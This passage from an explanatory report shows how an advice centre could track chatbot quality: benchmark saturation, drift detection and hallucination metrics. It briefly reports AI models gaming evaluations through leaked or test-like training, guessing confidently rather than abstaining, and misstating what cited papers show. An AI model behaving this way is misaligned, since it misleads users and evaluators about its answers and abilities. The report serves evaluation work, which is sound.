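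To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error. They convert the result, *R*, into an index, exp(−*R*²), which is 1 when the two models are tied and close to 0 when the gap is clear. But they calculate the standard error as though each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating.

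The index depends heavily on the number of questions used to calculate it. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, scores of 96% and 94% give an index of about 0.66. If the calculation used all 10,000, the index would be practically zero, because a two-point gap would then be far larger than chance would explain. When the researchers used the full number for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation levels, although their ranking changed little. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore more reliable than the exact share that are saturated.

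### Leaked questions and training to the test

If a model's training data includes a published question and its answer, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar questions. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on the SimpleQA Verified benchmark.

Companies can also train a model on many tasks that resemble a benchmark's questions, even if the questions themselves are private. This can make the score misleading, depending on what the score is for. Training on thousands of realistic legal enquiries may make the model better at the centre's work, but training only on the benchmark's peculiar format may not.

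In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its index to prevent gaming. The evidence on how much privacy helps is mixed. Akhtar and colleagues found that privacy had little effect on saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation is also a different problem from leakage, because a private test still saturates when models really improve.

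Comparing scores on public and private questions is a more direct check for memorisation. When Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models on AA-Omniscience v1.1, the average net scores differed by only 0.2 points and the correlation was 0.991. If many models had memorised the public answers, they should have done clearly better on the public questions. The result doesn't rule out training on similar questions, which would raise both scores. An average could also hide a problem with a single model.

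The centre can run the same check by publishing ten of its questions and keeping the rest private. If the chatbot improves much more on the published questions than on the private ones over several rounds, it has probably been exposed to them. With only ten published questions, though, a small difference would be weak evidence.

### Fixed or fresh questions

The main reason to keep the same questions is that they make comparisons between rounds more precise. If the centre drew 50 new questions for every round, a chatbot with an unchanged success rate of 70% could seem to gain or lose up to 18 points by chance. With fixed questions, the only chance differences come from variation in the chatbot's answers. Fixed questions also keep the difficulty the same and let the centre reuse its answer key.

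But fixed questions become less useful over time. They can leak or become too easy, and clients' problems may change. The centre may also refine its instructions to the chatbot using the same questions, which would raise the score more than it improves answers to other enquiries. New questions avoid these problems and can cover laws that didn't exist when the test began.

Choosing new questions because current systems fail them creates a different bias. SimpleQA began with questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and later filtering selected some that were also hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models missed some of the questions by bad luck or because of their particular gaps in knowledge. A later model with different gaps would score better even if it knew no more overall, which would exaggerate progress. A random draw from real enquiries avoids this bias.

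For a small private test, precision matters more than the risk of a leak, so most questions should stay the same until the score nears the maximum or the answers go out of date. The case for regularly replacing questions is stronger for a famous public benchmark, because companies have more reason to train for it and its owners can pay for enough questions to keep the noise low.

If the centre could manage 200 questions, it might keep 150 as a private, fixed core and replace the other 50 each year with a random draw from recent enquiries. With the core, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 10 points, assuming again that 5% of answers change from right to wrong. Each year's new questions would show how well the chatbot answers what clients are asking now. If the law changes the answer to a core question, the centre should drop that question from both rounds before comparing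 them.

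## Detecting changes between tests

A provider may change a chatbot between two full tests without telling anyone. The advice centre can't run 200 questions every day to catch this, but it can run a much smaller check that shows when a full retest is worthwhile.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability

In 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse since its launch, and a widely shared study seemed to confirm it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

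Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model gains its capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first stage. Companies then fine-tune it regularly, at lower cost, and this affects which capabilities it displays in response to a particular prompt.

The first version of the study asked only about primes, so "yes" was always correct. Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". On primes alone, guessing as the March snapshot did scores nearly 100% and guessing as the June snapshot did scores nearly zero, though neither requires any mathematics.

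Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the 84% and 51% come from this mixed set. Always guessing "composite" would score 50% on it, which explains the June result, but the March snapshot now seems to have had some skill. The choice of numbers may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30, while about 95% of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range have such a factor, so a few divisions would identify most of them. The June snapshot no longer worked through any steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It may have stopped checking rather than lost the ability to check.

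The study's programming test is an even clearer example of a misleading score. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy problems, asked for "the code only", and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. The June snapshot put formatting marks around its code, and the judge rejected these replies because the marks aren't valid code.

| GPT-4 programs that passed | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
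| Reply exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| After removing text that wasn't code | 52% | 70% |

The first row suggests a collapse, while the second suggests an improvement. Because the test had only 50 problems, the 18-point gain is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but there is no sign that it had become worse.

Formatting can also make progress look larger than it is. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March snapshot found the right answer, but the surrounding software couldn't read its reply.

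A tester who keeps the raw outputs can score them both strictly and after cleaning up the formatting. The cleaned score is better evidence of ability, but the strict one matters to anyone whose software depends on the format. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress that a change in behaviour can break a working product even if the model is as capable as before.

### How much an unchanged system varies

GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between its March and June snapshots. Chen and colleagues also ran each snapshot twice, and the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one. Most of the 27% therefore reflected a real difference between the snapshots.

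Comparing the wording of replies is much less useful. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini gave about 24 distinct replies per 100 runs of identical prompts, even at temperature zero. Many could have been harmless rewordings, so a tester should compare the answers rather than the exact text.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends calibrating tests that detect changes in a model, as a laboratory calibrates a scale. A null test compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The tester then makes changes of known size to see which ones the test can detect. For this step, the paper used two small models fine-tuned on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. One model could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers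 hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An overall score would have missed the shift because it affected only some kinds of question.

The centre can do something similar by asking its questions twice in one day, then once more with web search turned off. If turning off search makes no difference to the score, the centre probably can't use those questions to detect whether the provider has weakened search.

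It also helps to include a system that should not have changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the audit that found a reversal in one API connection, compared its October 2025 results with another team's from August. GPT-5's results went from about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive to roughly the opposite, while GPT-4o's barely changed. This makes it less likely that a difference between the teams' methods caused the reversal.

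Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested consistency by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions whose answers staff annotated by hand. A chatbot counted as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and there were a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

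A chatbot can be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday without anyone changing it. If its success rate on a question is always 70%, exactly one of two answers will be right 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Asking the question several times each day helps separate this randomness from a real change.

### Tracking the probabilities behind an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some APIs return the highest of these as log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes at very little cost:

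1. Send the model a very short prompt, the single letter "x", and request one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
3. Repeat this several times in each of two periods and average each token's log probability within each period. Averaging is necessary because the numbers fluctuate slightly with the hardware and with other users' requests.
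4. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then take the mean of these differences, *S*. If one token moves from −1.6 to −1.4 and another from −3.0 to −3.4, *S* is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3.
5. Pool the records from both periods, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and recalculate *S* each time. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a larger *S* than the real periods did, chance is an unlikely explanation.

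The last step is a permutation test, which shuffles records between periods. If nothing changed, it shouldn't matter which period a record came from, so the shuffles show how large *S* can get by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It scored 0.915, which means that 91.5% of the time, a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model gave a higher *S* than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5. A check based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the overall advantage is uncertain. But tracking log probabilities was far better at detecting some small changes. It reliably detected when about one in a thousand of a model's numbers had been set to zero, while the algebra check did so only when about one in sixteen had been. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tracking would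 cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra check.

They also monitored 189 API endpoints (each a connection to one model at one provider) from 10 providers, querying them hourly. The monitoring lasted more than four months, though they observed the average endpoint for less than three. They reported a change only when *S* was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Using this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, about 35% of endpoints will change at least once in six months.

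Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Calling such a model through a provider therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays the same. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed any particular one.

The method can't tell whether a change made the answers better or worse. One of the suspected changes was probably a superficial difference in how the service turned tokens into text. Few services return the numbers the method needs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded did. The method also can't detect changes that don't affect the first token's probabilities, or changes to an app that runs on top of the API.

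### Changes traced to a cause

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) ran a longer series of tests for *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*. Over 18 months, they repeatedly asked four GPT models to predict materials' band gaps, which determine how well the materials conduct electricity. The largest deviation from a model's average error was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. They traced the 43% to a change in the GPT-4o endpoint on 20 November 2024. The other figures are harder to interpret because the largest of several deviations always includes some chance variation. None of the four figures shows whether a model was improving or declining over the whole period.

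Sometimes the provider explains what happened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reported that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code, and chose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

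Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A small outside test would have had the same problem. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, a news summary, reports that the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, a 70% success rate would have fallen only to 59%. That 11-point drop is smaller than the 13-point margin of error of the 50-question test in the earlier example.

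A second account followed in April 2026, after six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that three overlapping product changes caused the complaints, and that the model and the API were unaffected.

| Change to Claude Code | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce waiting | 4 March | 7 April |
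| Bug in a feature meant to save computation | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April |

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort gave only slightly worse results on most tasks in internal tests, but users quickly noticed a difference. Anthropic acknowledged that neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

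Tests of the API, including log-probability tracking, would have missed all three changes, so the centre should run its daily questions through the app its volunteers use. These accounts also show that users who complain about a decline may be right even when the company's test results look normal. But the accounts cover only episodes that a provider chose to investigate and disclose, so they can't show how often users are wrong.

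### Newer versions that score lower

Announced releases can make some results worse too. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open model families, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Of the 40 changes from one generation to the next, 19 were declines. The average change, up or down, was 8.0 points, compared with about 2.2 points expected from noise.

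But the gains were larger than the losses. Fan and colleagues' scores imply an average gain of 2.3 points per generation, and 13 of the 20 scores were higher in the third generation than in the first. Six of the 19 declines were smaller than the average change expected from noise. A user who upgrades can't assume that every score will rise, but the audit doesn't show that the families were getting worse overall.

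All the models were small by current standards, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form. Each benchmark had only 200 questions, and four of the five were non-standard versions. The researchers cut replies off after 64 tokens, about 50 words, even when the prompt asked for an explanation before the answer. A wordier new model could have lost points for running out of space, much as GPT-4 lost points for its formatting.

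Closed models don't always improve steadily. *DelusionEval* (2026) found that the share of replies with delusion-related behaviour rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4.

### A daily check with a control chart

The centre can use a control chart, a graph of repeated measurements with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. For example, it could choose 20 questions with short, easily checked answers, such as how many days a landlord has to return a deposit. Every day, a volunteer would ask the chatbot all 20 in new chats with the same settings and record how many it gets right. The cost should be low because the check is useful only if it continues. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

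For the first four weeks, the centre only collects a baseline. Suppose the chatbot averages 16 correct answers out of 20. If every question has the same 80% chance of success, the standard deviation of the daily score is √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8. Limits are commonly set three standard deviations from the average. Here the lower limit is 16 − 5.4 = 10.6, so a score of 10 or less triggers an alarm.

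The binomial distribution gives a 0.26% chance of such a score on any day when nothing has changed. Over 365 such days, that averages about 0.95 false alarms, with about a 61% chance of at least one. Checking five chatbots this way would produce nearly five false alarms a year. Limits at two standard deviations would produce about 16 false alarms a year for a single chatbot, and volunteers would soon stop taking them seriously.

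The wide limit reacts slowly to small changes. If the success rate falls to 70%, the chance of an alarm is 4.8% a day, so the average wait is 21 days. Chauvin and colleagues suggest exploring CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time. In the centre's version, the volunteer keeps a running total that starts at zero, adds 15 minus the day's score each day, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 8. Fifteen is halfway between the usual 16 correct answers and the 14 expected after a ten-point drop. Scores of 13, 14, 12 and 13 would take the total to 2, 3, 6 and 8, triggering an alarm on the fourth day even though no score was near 10.

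| True success rate | Average wait with the daily limit | Average wait with the running total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 386 days | About 430 days |
| 70% | 21 days | About 8 days |
| 60% | 4 days | About 3 days |

The running total detects the ten-point drop much sooner, with slightly fewer false alarms. To detect improvements, the centre needs a second total that adds each day's score minus 17. The daily limit can't detect them, because three standard deviations above 16 is more than 20.

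Real questions won't all have an 80% chance of success. If the chatbot always gets the same 12 right and the same 2 wrong, and gets each of the other 6 right two thirds of the time, the average is still 16, but the standard deviation is only about 1.2. The centre should therefore calculate its limits from the variation in its baseline scores.

After an alarm, the centre should ask the 20 questions again the same day. If the score is back to normal, the drop was probably due to chance or a brief fault, and the centre can return to its routine. If the score is still low, someone should read the replies to see whether only the format has changed, and check that the answer key is still correct. If neither explains the drop, the centre should run its full test. It should also record the date of the alarm, even if the provider has announced nothing, because the provider may later explain what happened.

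## Tracking how often a system states falsehoods

The advice centre's daily check counts correct answers. When that count falls, the chatbot may be stating more falsehoods, or it may be saying more often that it doesn't know. The difference matters a lot to a renter who acts on the reply. Companies and researchers publish "hallucination rates" to track false statements, but they use that name for several quantities, which can move in opposite directions when a system improves.

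### Four outcomes, five measures

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, classify replies as correct, partially correct, wrong or abstentions. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. They count "25" as partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" as wrong. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a source, they count an abstention.

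Suppose a tester asks an old system and a new one the same 100 questions. The old system gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. The new one gets 70 right and 21 wrong, and abstains on 9. Neither gives partial answers. In the formulas below, *c*, *p*, *w* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partial, wrong and abstaining replies, and *n* is their total.

| Measure | Formula | Old system | New system |
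|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c*/*n* | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong-answer share | *w*/*n* | 30% | 21% |
| Accuracy when answering | *c*/(*c* + *p* + *w*) | 57% | 77% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | *w*/(*p* + *w* + *a*) | 50% | 70% |
| Net score | 100(*c* − *w*)/*n* | 10 | 49 |

The new system is better on every measure except the conditional hallucination rate, which rises from 50% to 70%. It would therefore be accurate for a company to announce that false answers had fallen by almost a third and for a critic to reply that the hallucination rate had risen.

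The conditional rate covers only the questions that a system didn't get right, which is 60 questions for the old system and 30 for the new one. It can rise even if the new system makes no new mistakes. Suppose the new system has learned the answers to 21 questions that the old one abstained on and 9 that the old one got wrong. On the other 30 questions, it behaves as before, with 21 wrong answers and 9 abstentions. Its conditional rate rises to 70% only because the old system had abstained on most of the questions that the new one learned to answer.

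The conditional rate is still useful for finding out what a system does when it lacks the answer. A fair comparison of two systems on this behavior uses only the questions that both failed to answer correctly. Multiplying the conditional rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the wrong-answer share, which is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, for the new system.

None of the other measures is enough on its own either. A system that never answers has a wrong-answer share of zero, and one that answers a single easy question can have perfect accuracy when answering. A system that always abstained would get a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Accuracy and the wrong-answer share together give a much clearer picture than any single number.

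### AA-Omniscience in December 2026

AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge. Its questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, and have short, exact answers, such as names and dates. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis also tries the questions on models from many leading companies to make sure the test is hard enough. Models taking the test can't use web search or other tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

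In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's ranking, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its conditional rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the conditional rate could be from 51% to 63%.

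Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest conditional rate, 4%, at medium effort, so its share of wrong answers can't have been much above 4%. But it answered fewer questions correctly. Fable 5.2 had the three highest net scores, at different effort levels, and the lowest of them was 64. If Carbon scored no higher than that, its accuracy was at most about 66%.

Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who can check answers quickly, and Carbon is better for someone who has to trust them. If Carbon's accuracy is 60%, its wrong-answer share would be 1.6%, and Fable 5.2 would give 19 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 would then be more useful as long as a wrong answer does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. When the advice centre's volunteers look up each ruling, a wrong one wastes only a third as much time as a correct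 one saves, which would favour Fable 5.2. If they passed rulings on unchecked, Carbon would be safer.

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had the third-lowest conditional rate, at 8%. A model that small can't store many of the answers, so it probably reaches 8% by abstaining nearly all the time. If it got 5% of the questions right, its wrong-answer share would be under 8%, lower than Fable 5.2's, but hardly anyone would find it useful.

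The conditional rate also affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. In the firm's Intelligence Index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the conditional rate) counts for 5%. The new system in the example of 100 questions would gain three index points for its accuracy and lose one for its conditional rate. A system that answered nothing would get all five points for not hallucinating.

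### A year of progress on the same test

When the test launched in November 2025, the best net score was barely above zero. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis had chosen difficult questions, so this didn't mean that most chatbot answers were false. The wrong-answer shares below, and all but one of the launch net scores, are calculated from the published figures.

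| System | Date | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Conditional rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

At launch, Haiku 4.5 had the lowest conditional rate, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, yet GPT-5 answered half of all the test questions wrong. Opus 4.1 had the best net score because it was fairly accurate and abstained more often.

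The change from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2 resembles the invented example. The leading model's wrong-answer share fell from 31% to 12%, while its conditional rate rose from 48% to 57%. Someone who followed only the conditional rate would think the best model had become less trustworthy.

The comparison is inexact because the current version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and uses a different AI grader. But the revision lowered most models' scores, so the large fall in wrong answers is probably real and may be understated. The rise in the conditional rate is less certain because the remaining questions are harder.

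The overall leader may also not be the best in a particular field. At launch, Opus 4.1 led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

### Why training and scoring can reward guessing

Some false statements originate in pre-training, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, apart from small correction terms, a model's error rate when writing statements is at least twice its error rate when judging whether a given statement is valid. The model therefore can't reliably write true statements of a kind that it can't tell apart from false ones.

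Birthdays are an example, because they follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but common tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and gets nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A company that trains its models to do well on such tests also trains them to guess.

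The people who rate answers during training can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns on average

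*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience's net score. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of three points (the paper mistakenly prints two), and 90% gives nine.

Their argument explains why guessing raises test scores, but it doesn't measure how much of today's guessing comes from that incentive. Companies can resist the incentive. Anthropic and Google faced the same popular benchmarks, but when not told to guess, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined almost none.

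*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But the proof doesn't establish how often hallucinations must occur in ordinary use. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are correct, which would let them abstain when they are likely to be wrong.

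### Recall, documents, search and long work

AA-Omniscience measures closed-book recall, meaning answers that rely only on what the model learned in training. People also ask chatbots to explain a document, search the web or write long reports, and each task tends to produce a different kind of false statement.

| Kind of work | Typical false statement | What the tester needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
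| Closed-book recall | A wrong name or date | An answer key |
| Supplied document | A clause that the lease doesn't contain | The document |
| Web search | A real ruling that doesn't support the claim | The cited pages |
| Long agent work | One invented figure in a long report | All the source files |

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests AI agents on 120 long, private tasks that involve reading case files and writing legal documents, such as memos and deposition summaries. One AI judge lists statements that contradict the files or have no basis in them, and another checks each one and removes any that were flagged by mistake. An agent fully passes a task only if its document meets every requirement and contains no material falsehood, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

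| System, at its highest effort | Requirements met | Material falsehoods per task | Tasks passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Fable 5.2, the leader in closed-book recall, produced about twelve times as many material falsehoods per task as GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the requirements than any other system in the top fifteen, but it also produced the most falsehoods. A tester who checked only whether the documents covered everything would have ranked it first.

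The size of these differences may depend on the checker. Artificial Analysis uses an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, to look for falsehoods. All eight OpenAI entries in the top fifteen have fewer than 0.1 material falsehoods per task, while every other entry has at least 0.36. The firm found little favouritism by the three judges that grade the requirements, but that finding doesn't cover the separate check for falsehoods. Counting falsehoods per task also puts systems that write longer documents at a disadvantage.

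The test also wouldn't have caught the tenant's invented ruling, because it compares statements with the case files and doesn't check citations to case law.

The measured rate can depend heavily on the unit counted. Harvey, the legal software company that supplied the tasks, has also published a hallucination rate that divides the number of sentences with a hallucinated claim by the total number of sentences in a response. If a 200-sentence memo has one false sentence, its rate is 0.5% by that measure, but the share of memos with any falsehood is 100%. A low rate per sentence can still leave errors in most long documents. If each sentence independently had a 0.5% chance of being false, about 63% of 200-sentence memos would contain at least one falsehood (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

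Web search can help by giving the model a source to work from. In 2024, Stanford HAI reported that legal research tools with document retrieval hallucinated on at least one query in six, although some sellers had promised "hallucination-free" citations. An earlier study by the same group found that general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. This suggests that retrieval greatly reduced hallucinations but didn't eliminate them, though both results are too old to describe current tools.

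Kalai and colleagues expect some errors to remain even with better search. When a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing, and finding a page doesn't prevent calculation mistakes. A system can also find a real source and misstate what it shows.

### Open questions that sound already studied

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested this last kind of error by asking six frontier systems whether anyone had already studied a research question. The 40 questions came from papers newly accepted at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers appeared after the systems were trained, and the systems could not find them by searching. Peer reviewers had accepted the work as new, so the right answer was that the questions were still open.

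Each system first searched the literature and gave an ordinary answer. In a fresh session, it received the papers it had found and had to judge, yes or no, whether anyone had studied the question.

| System | Judged the question open | Made this clear in its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
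| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

GPT-6 Astra would score 98% on a short-answer test, but its advice would hardly ever state clearly that the question was open. The ordinary answers rarely claimed that someone had already done the study. They usually conceded that the question was open, but described most of the study as already done in related work.

Some of this might pass for reasonable caution, but many specific claims about the cited papers were false. The systems said 43 times that a paper answered the question or differed from it in only one main respect. An independent check by GPT-6 Astra found 34 of these claims wrong, and the systems themselves rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. They were much clearer about questions that someone had already studied. They plainly acknowledged the earlier study in 88% to 100% of cases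 where the paper with the answer was available.

Zyskind also gave 22 models of widely varying ability the same papers. More capable models judged the questions more accurately (a correlation of 0.65), but the gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers was also larger (a correlation of 0.81). Scores on short-answer tests could therefore improve while ordinary answers became more misleading. However, Zyskind compared different models and didn't follow one product over time.

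The study has several limits. With only 40 questions, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's 8% runs from 0% to 18%. Most of the questions concerned machine learning. AI models rather than people classified the answers, and two such models agreed on 87% of the answers. When Zyskind asked other AI models to act as readers and decide whether to pursue the project, they recommended dropping it after only one of 240 answers. More often, they advised explaining how the project differed from earlier work.

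The problem seems fixable. Zyskind built new answers from a fixed template that began with the system's own yes-or-no judgement and used the system's separate checks of the papers. This raised GPT-6 Astra's share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. Asking the systems to start with their judgement helped much less, raising the average share from 52% to 63% when they all had the same papers.

The advice centre could test for a similar error by asking about a deposit dispute that no court has decided. If the chatbot presents a loosely related ruling as settling the matter, a volunteer can open a new chat, paste in the ruling and ask whether the court decided that exact point.

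### Wrong grades and outdated answer keys

Grading mistakes matter most for systems that make few false statements. Suppose a grader marks 2% of correct answers as wrong. That would add about 1.6 percentage points to Fable 5.2's wrong-answer share of 12%. For a system with 60% accuracy and a true wrong-answer share of 1.6%, it would add 1.2 points, making false answers look 75% more common than they are.

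Kalai and colleagues warn that AI graders also make the opposite mistake, occasionally accepting a confident bluff as correct. Jackson and colleagues chose their original grader because it agreed with human grading more closely than three alternatives did, but a tester still needs to know how often that grader is wrong on the questions in the test.

The centre can check this without regrading everything. Suppose an AI grader marks 10 of 200 replies as wrong. A volunteer rechecks those 10 and a random 50 of the other 190, and finds that 4 of the 10 were correct and that the grader missed one false statement among the 50. That suggests about four missed falsehoods among the 190, so the best estimate is 6 + 4 = 10 false replies, or 5%. This matches the grader's total because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. The estimate of missed falsehoods is very uncertain because it depends on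 a single reply.

An answer key can also become wrong when the facts change. Suppose a new law changes the answers to 3 of the centre's 50 questions and nobody updates the key. A chatbot that searches the web and correctly describes the new law would lose 6 points, while an old snapshot that still describes the previous law would lose none.

Questions that specify a date or version stay valid longer. Jackson and colleagues' question-writing agent changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The centre could write, "On 1 December 2026, how many days did a landlord have to return a deposit?" It should also record separately any false answers that used to be true, since Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. Better search may correct these answers, but it won't necessarily stop a chatbot from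 inventing things.

### Reporting the results

A useful report states which system the tester used, when, and in what configuration, including any instruction about guessing. Companies' own figures may come from a more favourable setting than the one people use. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra, it noted that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Two Stanford researchers told the magazine that the model's technical documentation did not always explain the evaluations properly.

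The report should then give all four outcomes for each type of task and weight false statements by the harm they do. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general benchmarks, because harm depends on the user and the task. An organisation with one known use can estimate them more easily. The centre's report might look like this, with invented results:

*Free app, model not shown. Web search on, no instruction about guessing. Tested 1–3 December 2026, with 100 questions per task type. A volunteer checked every reply against the sources.*

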